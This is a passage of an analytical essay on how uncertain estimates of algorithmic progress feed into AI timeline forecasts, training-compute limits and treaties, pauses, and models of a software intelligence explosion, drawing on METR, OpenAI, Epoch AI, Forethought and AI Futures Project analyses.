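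The figure is 1.4 when models from all developers are included. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other developers' models. Progress was already fast in the earlier period. According to Epoch AI, the best score on the public index rose 14 points a year after reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for other models.

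A capability score that rises 1.9 times as fast does not mean that the annual efficiency gain is 1.9 times as large. In the regression equation, capability grows by k(g + d) a year. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration, so d stays the same. If k also stays the same, the new rate is

g_new = 1.9 × (g + d) − d

The next table starts from an annual gain of 3× and compute growth of 4.1× a year, the values in the earlier example about errors in compute.

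| Capability growth compared with before | Source of the figure | Implied annual efficiency gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times | Lowest alternative analysis | 3.9× |
| 1.4 times | All developers | 8.2× |
| 1.5 times | Lower end of the interval | 10× |
| 1.9 times | Central estimate | 29× |
| 2.8 times | Upper end of the interval | 280× |

A jump from 3× to 29× a year is hard to believe. A rise in k is more likely, meaning that the same growth in effective compute now adds more points to the index. That could happen if Anthropic trains more on tasks like those in benchmarks. The acceleration may well be real, but nobody can convert it into a rate of algorithmic progress without knowing k.

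Anthropic has data that would help in weighing these claims. While preparing *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR saw estimates of algorithmic progress during its visit, but Anthropic removed them from the public version. METR writes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR also warns that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the question.

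METR guesses that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, puts AI's share below half, arguing that Anthropic would also have bought more compute for experiments as its researchers became more productive.

### OpenAI's reports on research acceleration

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that its researchers' AI agents did 3.1 workdays of work for each human workday in mid-August, counting eight hours of running time as a workday. In OpenAI's November report, the average was 5.7 agent workdays per researcher per day, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Without human help, agents completed 46% of delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%.

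These rates can rise even if the agents don't improve. Suppose agents succeed at 60% of routine tasks and 20% of difficult ones. If routine tasks grow from 10% to 65% of the tasks researchers delegate, the overall success rate rises from 24% to 46%. OpenAI's mix of tasks did change, so better delegation could account for part of the increase. For the September report, an AI system judged whether each task had succeeded, and OpenAI left out the unclear cases.

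Even a perfectly measured success rate would not measure efficiency, meaning how much compute a model of a given ability needs. A finished task affects that amount of compute only if it leads to a useful experiment, the experiment finds a real improvement, and the improvement still works in a large training run. OpenAI itself expects overall progress to lag behind its measures, because the tasks that are hardest to automate become the bottleneck and experiments need compute.

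There are already signs of such a bottleneck. Grendel1209 (2026), a forum commenter, points out in *Grendel1209's Shortform* that in OpenAI's November charts, experiments per researcher had nearly levelled off, while use of coding tools had grown about tenfold since July. The outputs OpenAI tracks in that report are lines of code, experiments and a capability index. The interviews bear more directly on algorithmic progress. Researchers credited people with the GPT-6 Astra ideas they discussed, but said OpenAI's coding agent had helped produce key pre-training insights for that model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

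Google has also released internal data, in the model card for Gemini 4 Argon. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared both companies' data with the length of tasks that benchmark scores predict agents would complete 80% of the time. The predictions were 33 times too long for OpenAI's internal work and 41 times too long for Google's. Benchmark gains may therefore be a poor guide to how much more research an agent can do.

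Claims about staff productivity have a similar problem. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that making engineers 1.6 times as fast speeds up overall AI progress by only 1.15 to 1.2 times. The effect is smaller because engineering is only part of research labour, algorithmic progress also depends on compute for experiments, and algorithmic progress is only part of AI progress. An analyst at METR (2026) guessed that researchers would have to become about 3.5 times as productive for research as a whole to go twice as fast. Even if algorithmic research went 1.2 times as fast, an annual gain of 3× would rise only to 3.7× (3^1.2).

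The productivity figures themselves are also uncertain, since they often come from staff surveys. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that the survey results gave little evidence about the level of risk, partly because of the sample size and how the questions were framed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asks Anthropic to publish the exact question used in a later survey and how long people spent answering it.

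### What a company could publish

The most useful figure a company could publish is how many times less compute it takes to match last year's best model with this year's methods. To measure this, the company could train a new model until it matches the old one. As with the ratio suggested earlier for finding k, it could keep both compute totals secret but would have to avoid distillation. It also wouldn't need to reveal what it changed in its methods.

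That ratio would measure catch-up at close to frontier scale. To measure frontier progress, the company could train both years' recipes at several sizes and publish the ratio at each one. Gains of, for example, 3×, 4× and 5× at 10²², 10²³ and 10²⁴ FLOP would show that the new methods help more in larger runs. Outsiders could then judge how far to extend the trend. Separate ratios for pre-training and post-training would replace the informal 3×.

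Companies could also compare the gains they predicted from small experiments with the gains they got. If they predicted a combined gain of 4× from ten changes and the finished recipe achieved 2×, readers would know how much to discount the next list of promising ideas.

Competitors can learn from a published ratio how large an improvement is possible. A company worried about this could wait a year, publish a range, or let an outside group check the data and release only the result. Anthropic has given METR that kind of access. But Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't already public, so a future agreement would have to exempt the ratio from redaction before the assessors see it.

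## Carrying the uncertainty into timeline forecasts and compute limits

Until a company publishes such a ratio, forecasters have to work with ranges as wide as Anson Ho's 2× to 50× a year. A range this wide matters less than it first appears for predicting when AI will reach some ability, but a great deal for limits on training compute.

### From a rate to a date

A simple timeline model starts with the increase in effective compute that a capability requires, compared with today's best models, and divides its logarithm by the yearly growth rate:

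years = ln(required increase) / (g + d)

Suppose the capability needs a million times more effective compute, and training compute grows 5× a year. If algorithmic progress is 2× a year, effective compute grows 10× a year and the wait is 6.0 years. Progress of 10× a year shortens the wait to 3.5 years, and 50× shortens it to 2.5.

This calculation overstates the spread because it treats the millionfold requirement as known. Forecasters usually estimate such a requirement by comparing past gains in capability with past growth in effective compute, which also depends on g. If algorithmic progress was really 10× a year instead of 2×, the same past gains took far more effective compute, so k is lower and the remaining gains will also take more. The requirement rises to 50⁶, or about 16 billion times, and the wait is again 6.0 years.

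In terms of capability, the formula is

years = capability still to gain / (k(g + d))

The denominator is the yearly growth in capability, which anyone can measure from benchmark scores without knowing k, g or d. On the scale that Ho and Denain's team built, the best models gain about 0.55 units a year, so gaining one more unit takes about 1.8 years whether algorithms improve 3× or 20× a year. An error in g cancels against the matching error in k as long as compute keeps growing at its past rate and the trend in capability continues.

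### A requirement from outside the trend

The errors don't cancel if the estimate of required compute comes from something other than past AI progress. The best-known example, now mainly of historical interest, is Cotra's 2020 report on "biological anchors", written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Cotra estimated the compute needed for transformative AI from comparisons with the human brain and with evolution, then assumed that algorithmic progress would halve this requirement roughly every two to three years, which is only 1.3× to 1.4× a year.

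Later estimates for language models were much higher, and critics cited the report's slow rate as a main reason its median date, around 2050, looked too late. This criticism is strong if the requirement is fixed. In the million-fold example, raising progress from 1.3× to 2.7× a year shortens the wait from 7.4 years to 5.3.

### The AI Futures Project's model

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, also expresses its requirement as effective compute, but derives it from recent trends. Its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) forecasts the arrival of an "automated coder", an AI so useful that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using it for coding. The update estimates the effective compute this requires in three ways, by extrapolating METR's time horizons, the speedup that AI gives programmers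 ("uplift"), or AI revenue.

All three methods give similar dates, which the researchers find somewhat encouraging. This agreement is not evidence that the model has the right rate of algorithmic progress, because each method relies on a trend over time and an error in that rate would largely cancel out.

Their simplified version of the uplift method leaves out algorithmic progress altogether. It assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially:

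months = doubling time × log₂((uplift needed − 1) / (uplift today − 1))

Kokotajlo's median inputs are an uplift of 2× today, an uplift of 20× for an automated coder, and a doubling time of 5 months. These give 21 months from August 2026. The table changes one input at a time to another value from the update.

| Input changed | Months | Arrival |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21 | May 2028 |
| Doubling time of 3.5 months | 15 | November 2027 |
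| Uplift needed is 32× | 25 | September 2028 |
| Uplift today is 1.2× | 33 | May 2029 |
| Uplift today is 1.04× | 44 | April 2030 |

The last two rows use the ends of the range METR measured in an experiment. METR believes this range is too low because programmers who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. Even so, uncertainty about how useful AI is today can move the date by a year or more.

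The published forecasts combine the three methods with each forecaster's own judgement, and assume that companies go as fast as is technically feasible.

| Forecaster (August 2026) | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

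An earlier revision gives some idea of which inputs matter. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median from late 2029 to mid-2028. Kokotajlo had shortened the assumed doubling time of METR's time horizon from 5.5 months to 4, and cut the horizon an automated coder needs, at 80% reliability, from three years to one. On a plain exponential trend, the first change would bring the forecast forward by about 13 months and the second by about 6, which together roughly match the revision. The full model also lets the trend speed up, so this split is approximate.

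It is hard to tell from the data whether the trend speeds up. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fits four curve shapes to METR's results and finds that all four fit about equally well. The average date for reaching a time horizon of 125 years is July 2032 with steady exponential growth and December 2029 with a quadratic curve, while a curve that levels off almost never reaches that horizon. For a horizon of one month, the exponential and quadratic dates are only ten months apart.

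A forecast based on past trends can also be wrong because the trend changes. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published in November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues inferred from METR's report on Anthropic that AI had progressed at 1.7 times its historical rate. Three months earlier, even their most aggressive model-based distribution had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by then. If METR's estimate is right, the forecasters' distributions were too narrow, for reasons unrelated to how they divided past progress between compute and algorithms.

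### When compute growth slows

The split of AI progress between compute and algorithms matters once either begins to grow faster or slower. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, expect growth in training compute and research staff to slow, which would delay their forecast dates if AI's own contribution to research were not counted.

Suppose training compute has grown 4.1× a year and d then halves, so that compute grows only about 2× a year. If algorithms keep improving at their old rate, capability growth falls by the share

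0.5d / (g + d)

The faster algorithmic progress is, the less the slowdown matters. The last column of the table shows the delay for a capability that would have arrived in five years on the old trend.

| Annual gain from algorithms | Fall in capability growth | Delay to a five-year milestone |
|---|---|---|
| 1.57× | 38% | 3.0 years |
| 3× | 28% | 2.0 years |
| 10× | 19% | 1.2 years |
| 60× | 13% | 0.7 years |
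| Any rate, if algorithms slow in proportion to compute | 50% | 5.0 years |

The bottom row follows from the model that Whitfill and colleagues use. They assume that researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, and that compute for experiments is the limiting input:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here A is algorithmic efficiency, E is the compute used for experiments, β reflects how much harder new ideas become to find, and λ is the return to more experiments. After a while, g settles at λ/β times the growth rate of E. If compute for experiments and for training both grow half as fast, so does everything else:

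future horizon growth = (past horizon growth / past compute growth) × future compute growth

Neither k nor g appears in this formula, so their estimate of 3.5× a year doesn't affect their delay forecasts. If algorithmic progress didn't depend on compute, capability growth would fall by 14% to 34% across the 95% interval around that estimate. If algorithmic progress needed growing compute, the fall would be 50%. The size of the delay therefore depends more on whether algorithmic progress needs growing compute than on how fast that progress has been.

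Whitfill's team applied the formula to OpenAI's spending projections, in which compute grows at about its past rate until 2028 and then more slowly. With that slowdown, the forecast date for an AI that completes month-long tasks half the time is 2033 instead of 2029. For an AI that completes them 80% of the time, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the time needed to reach them comes after the slowdown begins.

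They tested two of their assumptions. Adding human researchers as a second input, with staff growing 1.6× a year, reduces the effect of halving compute growth only slightly, from 50% to about 45%. Letting the return to training compute decline with scale matters much more, raising the delay for week-long tasks at 50% reliability from two years to seven. The curve with declining returns fits their 30 data points a little better than a straight line, but it has an extra parameter and the points come from only two model families.

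The forecasts also assume there will be no "software-only singularity", in which AI systems improve algorithms ever faster without more chips. If that happened, slower compute growth would cause much less delay than they predict.

### A six-week pause that costs two or three days

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) announced that Anthropic had delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He called the delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) reports that, according to the AI Futures Project's model, the pause postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though the group thinks this is slightly too low.

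The main assumption behind this result is that research and development continue during the pause. A run that starts in January can use six more weeks of algorithmic improvements and perhaps more chips. If algorithms improve 3× a year and available compute grows 4.1×, effective compute rises by about a third in six weeks, so the later run produces a better model than the November run would have. Anthropic mainly loses a few weeks of using that model for research. If all research and chip purchases had stopped as well, every later date would have slipped by about six weeks. Amodei's description could still be fair, because a company can fall behind its competitors even if the date when somebody reaches a given capability barely changes.

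The group's estimates for other measures are larger. An "AI researcher" in the table is a system good enough to automate AI research fully.

| Measure | Median or rough delay |
|---|---|
| Six-week pause in pre-training, research continues | 2–3 days to dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day wait before using each new model for AI research | 2 weeks to an AI researcher, 4 weeks to automating nearly all office work |
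| The same with a 60- to 90-day wait | 2 months and 3.5–5 months |
| Capabilities research held to 15% of compute from January 2027 | 1 year to an "intelligence explosion" |

The last estimate comes from *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* by Larsen and Dean (2026), who call it rough. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) ran the group's model themselves and found that a 14-day wait delays superintelligence by 37 days. Their results check the arithmetic but not the model's assumptions. Gould and Bostock say the delays are short because researchers keep working with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse.

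### How quickly a compute limit loses its effect

Legal limits use training compute because regulators can estimate it before anyone knows what a model can do. The European Union's AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if it took more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train. If catch-up progress is 3× a year, a developer can match a model at that threshold with 10²⁴ FLOP after 2.1 years. At 60× a year, that takes less than seven months.

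Errors in k offer no protection here, because the limit is a fixed amount of physical compute and the capability is fixed too. The whole uncertainty in g affects the answer:

years until a capability comes within the limit = ln(compute needed today / limit) / g

| Annual gain | Source of the rate | Years for a capability that needs 100 times the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1.57× | Patel and Han, small runs | 10.2 |
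| 3× | The usual figure | 4.2 |
| 10× | Ho's best guess | 2.0 |
| 16× | Scher's median | 1.7 |
| 60× | Scher's weighted mean | 1.1 |

Ho's 80% interval of 2× to 50× a year corresponds to 6.6 years at the slow end and 1.2 years at the fast end. The flaws in the 60× figure matter little here, because replacing it with Scher's median adds only about six months.

Catch-up progress is the relevant rate because the question is how little compute someone needs to reproduce an existing capability. For a capability that no model has yet had, the frontier rate is more appropriate, though a developer could still start by distilling the best existing models.

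Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, argues that algorithmic progress would force the parties to a treaty banning large training runs to keep lowering the limit and eventually to monitor much smaller groups of chips. Barnett estimates that training a leading model takes 10,000 to 100,000 chips and says such limits would probably become unworkable if a single consumer chip were enough. Cutting the compute needed 100,000-fold would take 10.5 years at 3× a year and 2.8 years at 60×. Both figures extrapolate the trend far beyond what researchers have measured. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, likewise list algorithmic progress among the core difficulties of checking compliance.

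For this reason, Barnett argues that governments would also have to restrict some AI research if they wanted to hold back development for more than a few months. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues include such restrictions in their proposal for an agreement led by the United States and China. Whether a compute limit alone would work for only a few months depends on the safety margin as well as the rate of algorithmic progress. If a dangerous capability needs only three times the compute the limit allows, it comes within reach in about three months at 60× a year and in one year at 3×. With a margin of 100 times and the slower rate, the limit could work for several years without restrictions on research.

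### Limits that change the rate itself

These calculations assume that algorithms improve as fast under a limit as they did before it, but part of the measured progress came from methods that save more compute in larger runs. If new methods save 5× in a run of 10²⁴ FLOP but 3× in one of 10²² FLOP, a regulator who limits runs to 10²² FLOP should expect the smaller saving. Forethought estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves 3.5× a year when runs grow and 1.9× a year when their size is fixed. At those rates, a capability that now needs 100 times the limit would become possible within it after 3.7 or 7.2 years, respectively. The 1.9× estimate is uncertain because it comes from runs of 10¹⁸ FLOP, far below any limit now under discussion. Distillation and better data may also help small runs more than these estimates suggest.

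A treaty that restricted compute for experiments could slow progress much further. In the equation from Whitfill's team, if experiment compute (E) stops growing when progress is 3× a year, a 100-fold gain takes 16 years with β at 0.5 and 90 years with β at 1. It would take 4.2 years if progress stayed at 3× a year. The team uses only the ratio λ/β, so neither value of β is an estimate, and the calculation ignores researchers' labour. It still shows why the scope of a limit matters, because a ban on single large runs would leave developers free to use the same chips for thousands of small experiments.

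Regulators could also limit a measure of the finished model. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies agree not to go below certain levels of pre-training loss until they understand and monitor their models better. Better algorithms would not weaken such a limit the way they weaken a limit on compute, because a model that reaches the forbidden loss with less compute still breaks it.

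However, Kaplan (2026) notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pre-training loss does not depend on reinforcement learning. A company could therefore stay within the limit and keep improving its models through post-training. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) add in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that developers could manipulate the measure. For example, a very capable model that never used the letter Z would have a poor loss on ordinary text. They still think a simple loss limit would be good, though less good than other proposals for slowing AI development, and that it could be part of a wider set of measures. Regulators who adopted a loss limit would no longer need to know the rate of algorithmic progress in pre-training, but they would need to know how dangerous a model with a given loss could become after post-training.

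## Carrying the uncertainty into forecasts of accelerating AI research

If AI systems did AI research, better algorithms would let the same chips run more of them, and they could then find still better algorithms. A software intelligence explosion, which the previous section called a software-only singularity, is progress that accelerates in this way without new hardware. Whether progress would accelerate depends on a number that researchers estimate from past algorithmic progress. Errors in the measured rate of that progress therefore affect these forecasts directly, whereas in most timeline forecasts they largely cancel out.

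### The feedback loop

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, explains the loop with a toy example. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and the first two papers double the efficiency of AI software. After two months, the same chips can run two AI researchers. But ideas get harder to find, so the next doubling takes more papers. If it takes six, the two researchers need three months. If the third doubling takes 18, four researchers need four and a half months, and progress is slowing.

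Suppose instead that each doubling takes only 1.5 times as many papers as the last. The second doubling then takes a month and a half and the third just over a month. Efficiency in the toy example becomes infinite after eight months, though physical limits would slow real progress before that.

These cases differ in r, the returns to software research. Doubling the cumulative research effort multiplies efficiency by 2^r, so each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the one before. The slowing example has an r of about 0.6 and the accelerating one about 1.7. The threshold between slowing and accelerating is an r of 1, where each doubling takes twice as much work as the last but there are twice as many AI researchers to do it.

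The same condition follows from the equation that Whitfill's team used for experiments, with total research effort R in place of experiment compute:

growth rate of A = θ × A^(−β) × R^λ

r = λ/β

A is algorithmic efficiency and θ is a constant. If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, R is proportional to A, and the growth rate is proportional to A^(λ−β). This rate rises over time only if λ is larger than β, that is, if r is above 1.

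Eth and Davidson imagine that efficiency doubles in one month when AI first takes over the research. The next table extends their example, assuming that doubling the number of AI researchers doubles the pace of research (λ = 1).

| r | Time for each doubling, compared with the last | Efficiency gain in the first year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.32 | 4.4 times as long | 6× |
| 0.7 | 35% longer | 46× |
| 0.95 | 4% longer | 1,100× |
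| 1 | The same | 4,100× |
| 2 | 29% shorter | Unlimited after 3.4 months |

Whether r is above or below the threshold determines what happens in the long run, but the gain in the first year changes smoothly as r crosses it. With an r of 0.95, progress would eventually fizzle out, but the first year would still bring a gain of 1,100× if the first doubling took a month.

### From past progress to r

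If efficiency and research effort have both grown at steady rates, r is simply one rate divided by the other:

r = g/n

Here n is the yearly increase in the logarithm of research effort. Any bias in g changes r by the same proportion. In the earlier example, random errors in compute figures made a true gain of 3× a year look like 5.6×, which would make r 57% too high.

Raising the estimate of annual progress from 3× to 10× multiplies r by ln 10/ln 3, or about 2.1. An estimate of 0.5 would become 1.05, and any estimate between 0.48 and 1 would rise above the threshold of 1. In the survey for Epoch AI, Anson Ho says that this change should raise estimates of r "several-fold", which overstates the effect. The annual gain rises 3.3-fold, but r depends on its logarithm, so even raising the estimate from 3× to 50× would multiply r by only about 3.6.

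Ho adds that progress may have been slower before the recent growth in post-training. If progress of 10× a year applies only to the last few years, the value of n has to come from those years too.

Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, work through a case based on OpenAI from 2022 to 2025. Its compute spending grew about 3.7× a year and its staff about 2.3×, or 1.3 and 0.85 in natural log units. They give compute a weight of 0.67, their estimate of its share of research spending, so

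n = 0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85 ≈ 1.15

With algorithmic progress of 3× a year, r is about 0.95. With the same n, Patel and Han's 1.57× a year would give an r of 0.4, and Ho's 10× would give 2.0.

The growth in research effort is also uncertain. OpenAI's researchers use ideas from universities, where staff and computing power have probably grown more slowly. Including university research would lower n and raise r.

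### Published estimates of r

*Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) provides the most widely used estimates. It measures research effort in most fields by the number of people publishing papers, but uses the number of tests developers ran on proposed changes for the chess program Stockfish.

| Field | Assumed rate of progress | r | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | Doubling every 9 months (2.5× a year) | 1.4 | 0.8 to 2.4 |
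| Reinforcement learning, use of data | Every 11 months (2.1×) | 1.6 | 0.5 to 3.7 |
| Solvers for logic problems | Every 2 years (1.4×) | 3.5 | 1.3 to 6.9 |
| Linear programming | Every 6.3 years (1.1×) | 1.1 | 0.2 to 3.1 |
| Chess (Stockfish) | Measured at each update | 0.83 | About 0.6 to 1.1 |

Logic solvers have the highest r despite slow progress, because the number of researchers grew by only about 9% a year, compared with nearly 90% in computer vision. The two-year doubling time for logic solvers is also rough. Erdil and colleagues inferred it from the usual two-year doubling time for hardware and another paper's statement that algorithms had contributed at least as much.

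For each field except chess, they had only one average rate of progress. They started from a very broad prior for r, with a 90% interval from 0.03 to 37, and updated it on that single number. They seem to have calculated the resulting intervals as if the rate were known exactly. But the nine-month estimate for computer vision has a 95% interval from 3.55 to 25.4 months. Putting the ends of that interval into the simple ratio gives an r from 0.5 to 3.7, a wider range than the published one.

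For chess, which has the best data, the simple ratio gives an r of 2.4, about three times the estimate from the full series of updates. The ratio shows how a bias in g carries over to r, but it can be a poor estimate of r even when g is right.

Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* gives the chess result the most weight and concludes that the data are consistent with an explosion but not strong evidence for one. It also notes that the vision and reinforcement learning figures measure the compute or data needed for training. The feedback loop instead depends on how many AI researchers a fixed stock of chips can run, which may improve at a different rate.

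Eth and Davidson estimate that r is currently about 1 to 4, or 0.5 to 2 if hardware is fixed. They assume that efficiency doubles every six months, or 4× a year, midway between about eight months for training and four for the cost of running models. They calculated r separately from that rate, starting with estimates like those in the table and raising them by up to 2× for post-training and faster models and by up to another 2× for new capabilities. Updating their estimate of r with Ho's 10× a year would count some gains twice, because both figures already include post-training.

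### Gains that came from larger training runs

Dividing g by n attributes all algorithmic progress to research effort. If much of that progress came from using a few methods, such as the Transformer, in ever larger training runs, the true r on fixed hardware is lower. Ho argues that existing models of an explosion leave this out. Some include the compute used for experiments, but Ho knows of none that treats growth in training compute as a source of algorithmic progress.

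Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) accepts that if algorithms would improve half as fast with training compute held constant, r would be half as large, which "could very plausibly block" an explosion. Forethought's earlier comparison of algorithmic progress, 3.5× a year if training runs grow and 1.9× if they stay the same size, implies a reduction of almost exactly half.

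The right correction to r depends on the rate of progress, so halving it is not always appropriate. Holding compute constant removes s × d from the earlier equation g = g₀ + s × d. This is a fixed amount, about 0.56 a year based on the results from Gundlach's team. If measured progress is 3× a year, removing it halves g and lowers r from 0.95 to 0.47. If measured progress is 10× a year, g falls by only a quarter, and r falls from 2.0 to 1.5.

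Even that correction may be too large for recent models. The 0.56 comes from the growing advantage of Transformers over LSTMs, while Ho's 10× relies heavily on recent samples, where nearly every model is a Transformer. Applying both of Ho's corrections to the same estimate therefore mixes two periods. The correction for recent progress could be close to zero, or it could be large if reasoning training depends strongly on scale, but nobody has measured that dependence.

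Ho thinks an explosion is less likely after taking scale dependence into account, but still possible. He gives about a 15% chance to something as extreme as a 100,000-fold software gain in one year. AI researchers might find methods that save a lot of compute without larger training runs, or build much better training tasks. He suspects such methods are hard to find, since people would otherwise have found them already.

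Forethought argues that scale dependence can also raise the odds of an explosion. If different methods become useful at different scales, each increase in compute makes new discoveries possible. An explosion that began when training runs had reached 10³² FLOP might find many methods that don't help at 10²⁷. Good methods would also be easier to recognise, because their advantage would be larger. Even a badly built Transformer, for example, would clearly beat an LSTM at today's scale.

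This makes r more uncertain but only weakly supports raising it, since a new pool could also contain fewer useful methods than the old ones. Eth and Davidson also point out that past researchers could move on to new scales as hardware improved, while researchers with fixed hardware would have to keep searching the same pool. Returns might then diminish faster than they have historically.

Many recent improvements in data came from human experts, so AI systems that surpass those experts would have to create better material themselves. Forethought expects this to slow an explosion but not prevent it. If every step takes 50% longer, θ is lower but r is unchanged, so each step can still be faster than the last. This argument assumes the penalty stays the same. If good data becomes harder to make as AI gets further beyond human ability, r falls too.

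### Whether AI researchers would run out of compute for experiments

Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. With fixed hardware, millions of AI researchers would share the same chips for experiments.

Ho and Whitfill estimate the effect with a formula in which adding labour alone always helps, but less than adding labour and compute together. Only the portion of research input that comes from labour can then grow, so r is multiplied by about a third. Their estimate for OpenAI drops from 0.95 to about 0.3, and all their estimates for AI are then below 1.

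A stricter formula puts a ceiling on how much labour can help. Davidson (2025), in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, describes a version in which unlimited AI labour would speed up software progress about 30-fold. The ceiling is

maximum speed-up = (1/a)^(1/|ρ|)

where a is the weight on compute, and ρ, which is negative here, describes how poorly labour replaces compute. A weight of one half and a ρ of −0.2 give 32×. Raising the weight to two thirds lowers the ceiling to 7.6×, and changing ρ to −1 with equal weights lowers it to 2×. Small changes in assumptions that nobody can measure well therefore matter a great deal.

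*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates how well labour can replace compute in AI research. In the baseline model, the two are strong substitutes, so an intelligence explosion is plausible. In an alternative model, where experiments must grow with the size of leading training runs, there is almost no substitution, so more AI labour alone would achieve little. Whitfill and Wu had limited data on research compute and wages. The two models' opposite results show that the main uncertainty is what kind of experiments progress requires.

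Josephson (2025) argues in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* that the improvements that help most at large scale also take the most compute to find and test. A commenter replied that researchers first found the Transformer, mixture-of-experts models and multi-query attention in experiments of around 10¹⁹ FLOP, about ten million times smaller than leading training runs. On this view, small experiments can be enough to find methods that work best at large scale.

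Eth and Davidson also think AI researchers could work around the limit. More efficient algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs, and abundant AI labour could catch bugs, choose better experiments and stop them early. They point out that OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from runs with less than a thousandth of its compute. But predicting how one training recipe will scale is easier than predicting which of many new recipes will work best, as the shrinking gains of new optimisers suggest.

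The time needed to train each new AI system could also limit how fast AI research accelerates. Eth and Davidson suggest using part of every efficiency gain to shorten training. A 30× gain, for example, could cut a training run to a third of its length and still leave a 10× gain for a better model. They conclude that training time would probably delay an explosion rather than prevent it.

Recent models still treat these limits differently. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists human labour, data, and compute for experiments, training and running models as possible bottlenecks. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* leaves out the limits on training and experiment compute and examines only the question of when AI labour can replace human labour. Until then, r matters less than the factors in Jones (2025), *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*: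 the share of research tasks AI performs, how productive it is at them, and how much the remaining tasks slow research overall.

### Which conclusions depend on the rate of progress

The next table uses Ho and Whitfill's n of 1.15 to find the rate of past progress at which r would reach 1.

| Assumption about fixed hardware | Share of r that remains | Annual gain needed for r = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| No compute bottleneck | All | 3.2× |
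| Half of past progress came from larger training runs | 0.5 | 10× |
| Compute for experiments has a weight of 0.67 | 0.33 | 33× |
| Both of these limits | 0.17 | About 1,100× |
| Labour cannot replace compute for experiments | None | No rate is enough |

Without a bottleneck, the conclusion depends on which ordinary estimate of algorithmic progress is used. The usual 3× a year gives an r just below 1, while the 4× that Eth and Davidson assume gives 1.2. Neither figure is precise enough to establish whether r is above or below the threshold of 1.

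If half of past progress came from larger runs, the dividing line is exactly at Ho's best guess of 10× a year. Subtracting a fixed 0.56 from g instead of halving it would move the dividing line to 5.5×, so this case is also undecided.

The limit on experiments gives a more stable answer. It keeps r below 1 at 3× and 10× a year, and only the top of Ho's interval, which ends at 50×, exceeds the dividing line of 33×. But Ho and Whitfill's estimate of compute's share of research spending ranges from 0.59 to 0.75, which moves that line from 15× to about 115×. In the last two rows, no explosion occurs anywhere in Ho's interval.

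A temporary speed-up is possible at any of these rates, because it doesn't require r to exceed 1. However, extra AI researchers would have to be useful without extra chips, and a better estimate of g cannot show whether they would be.
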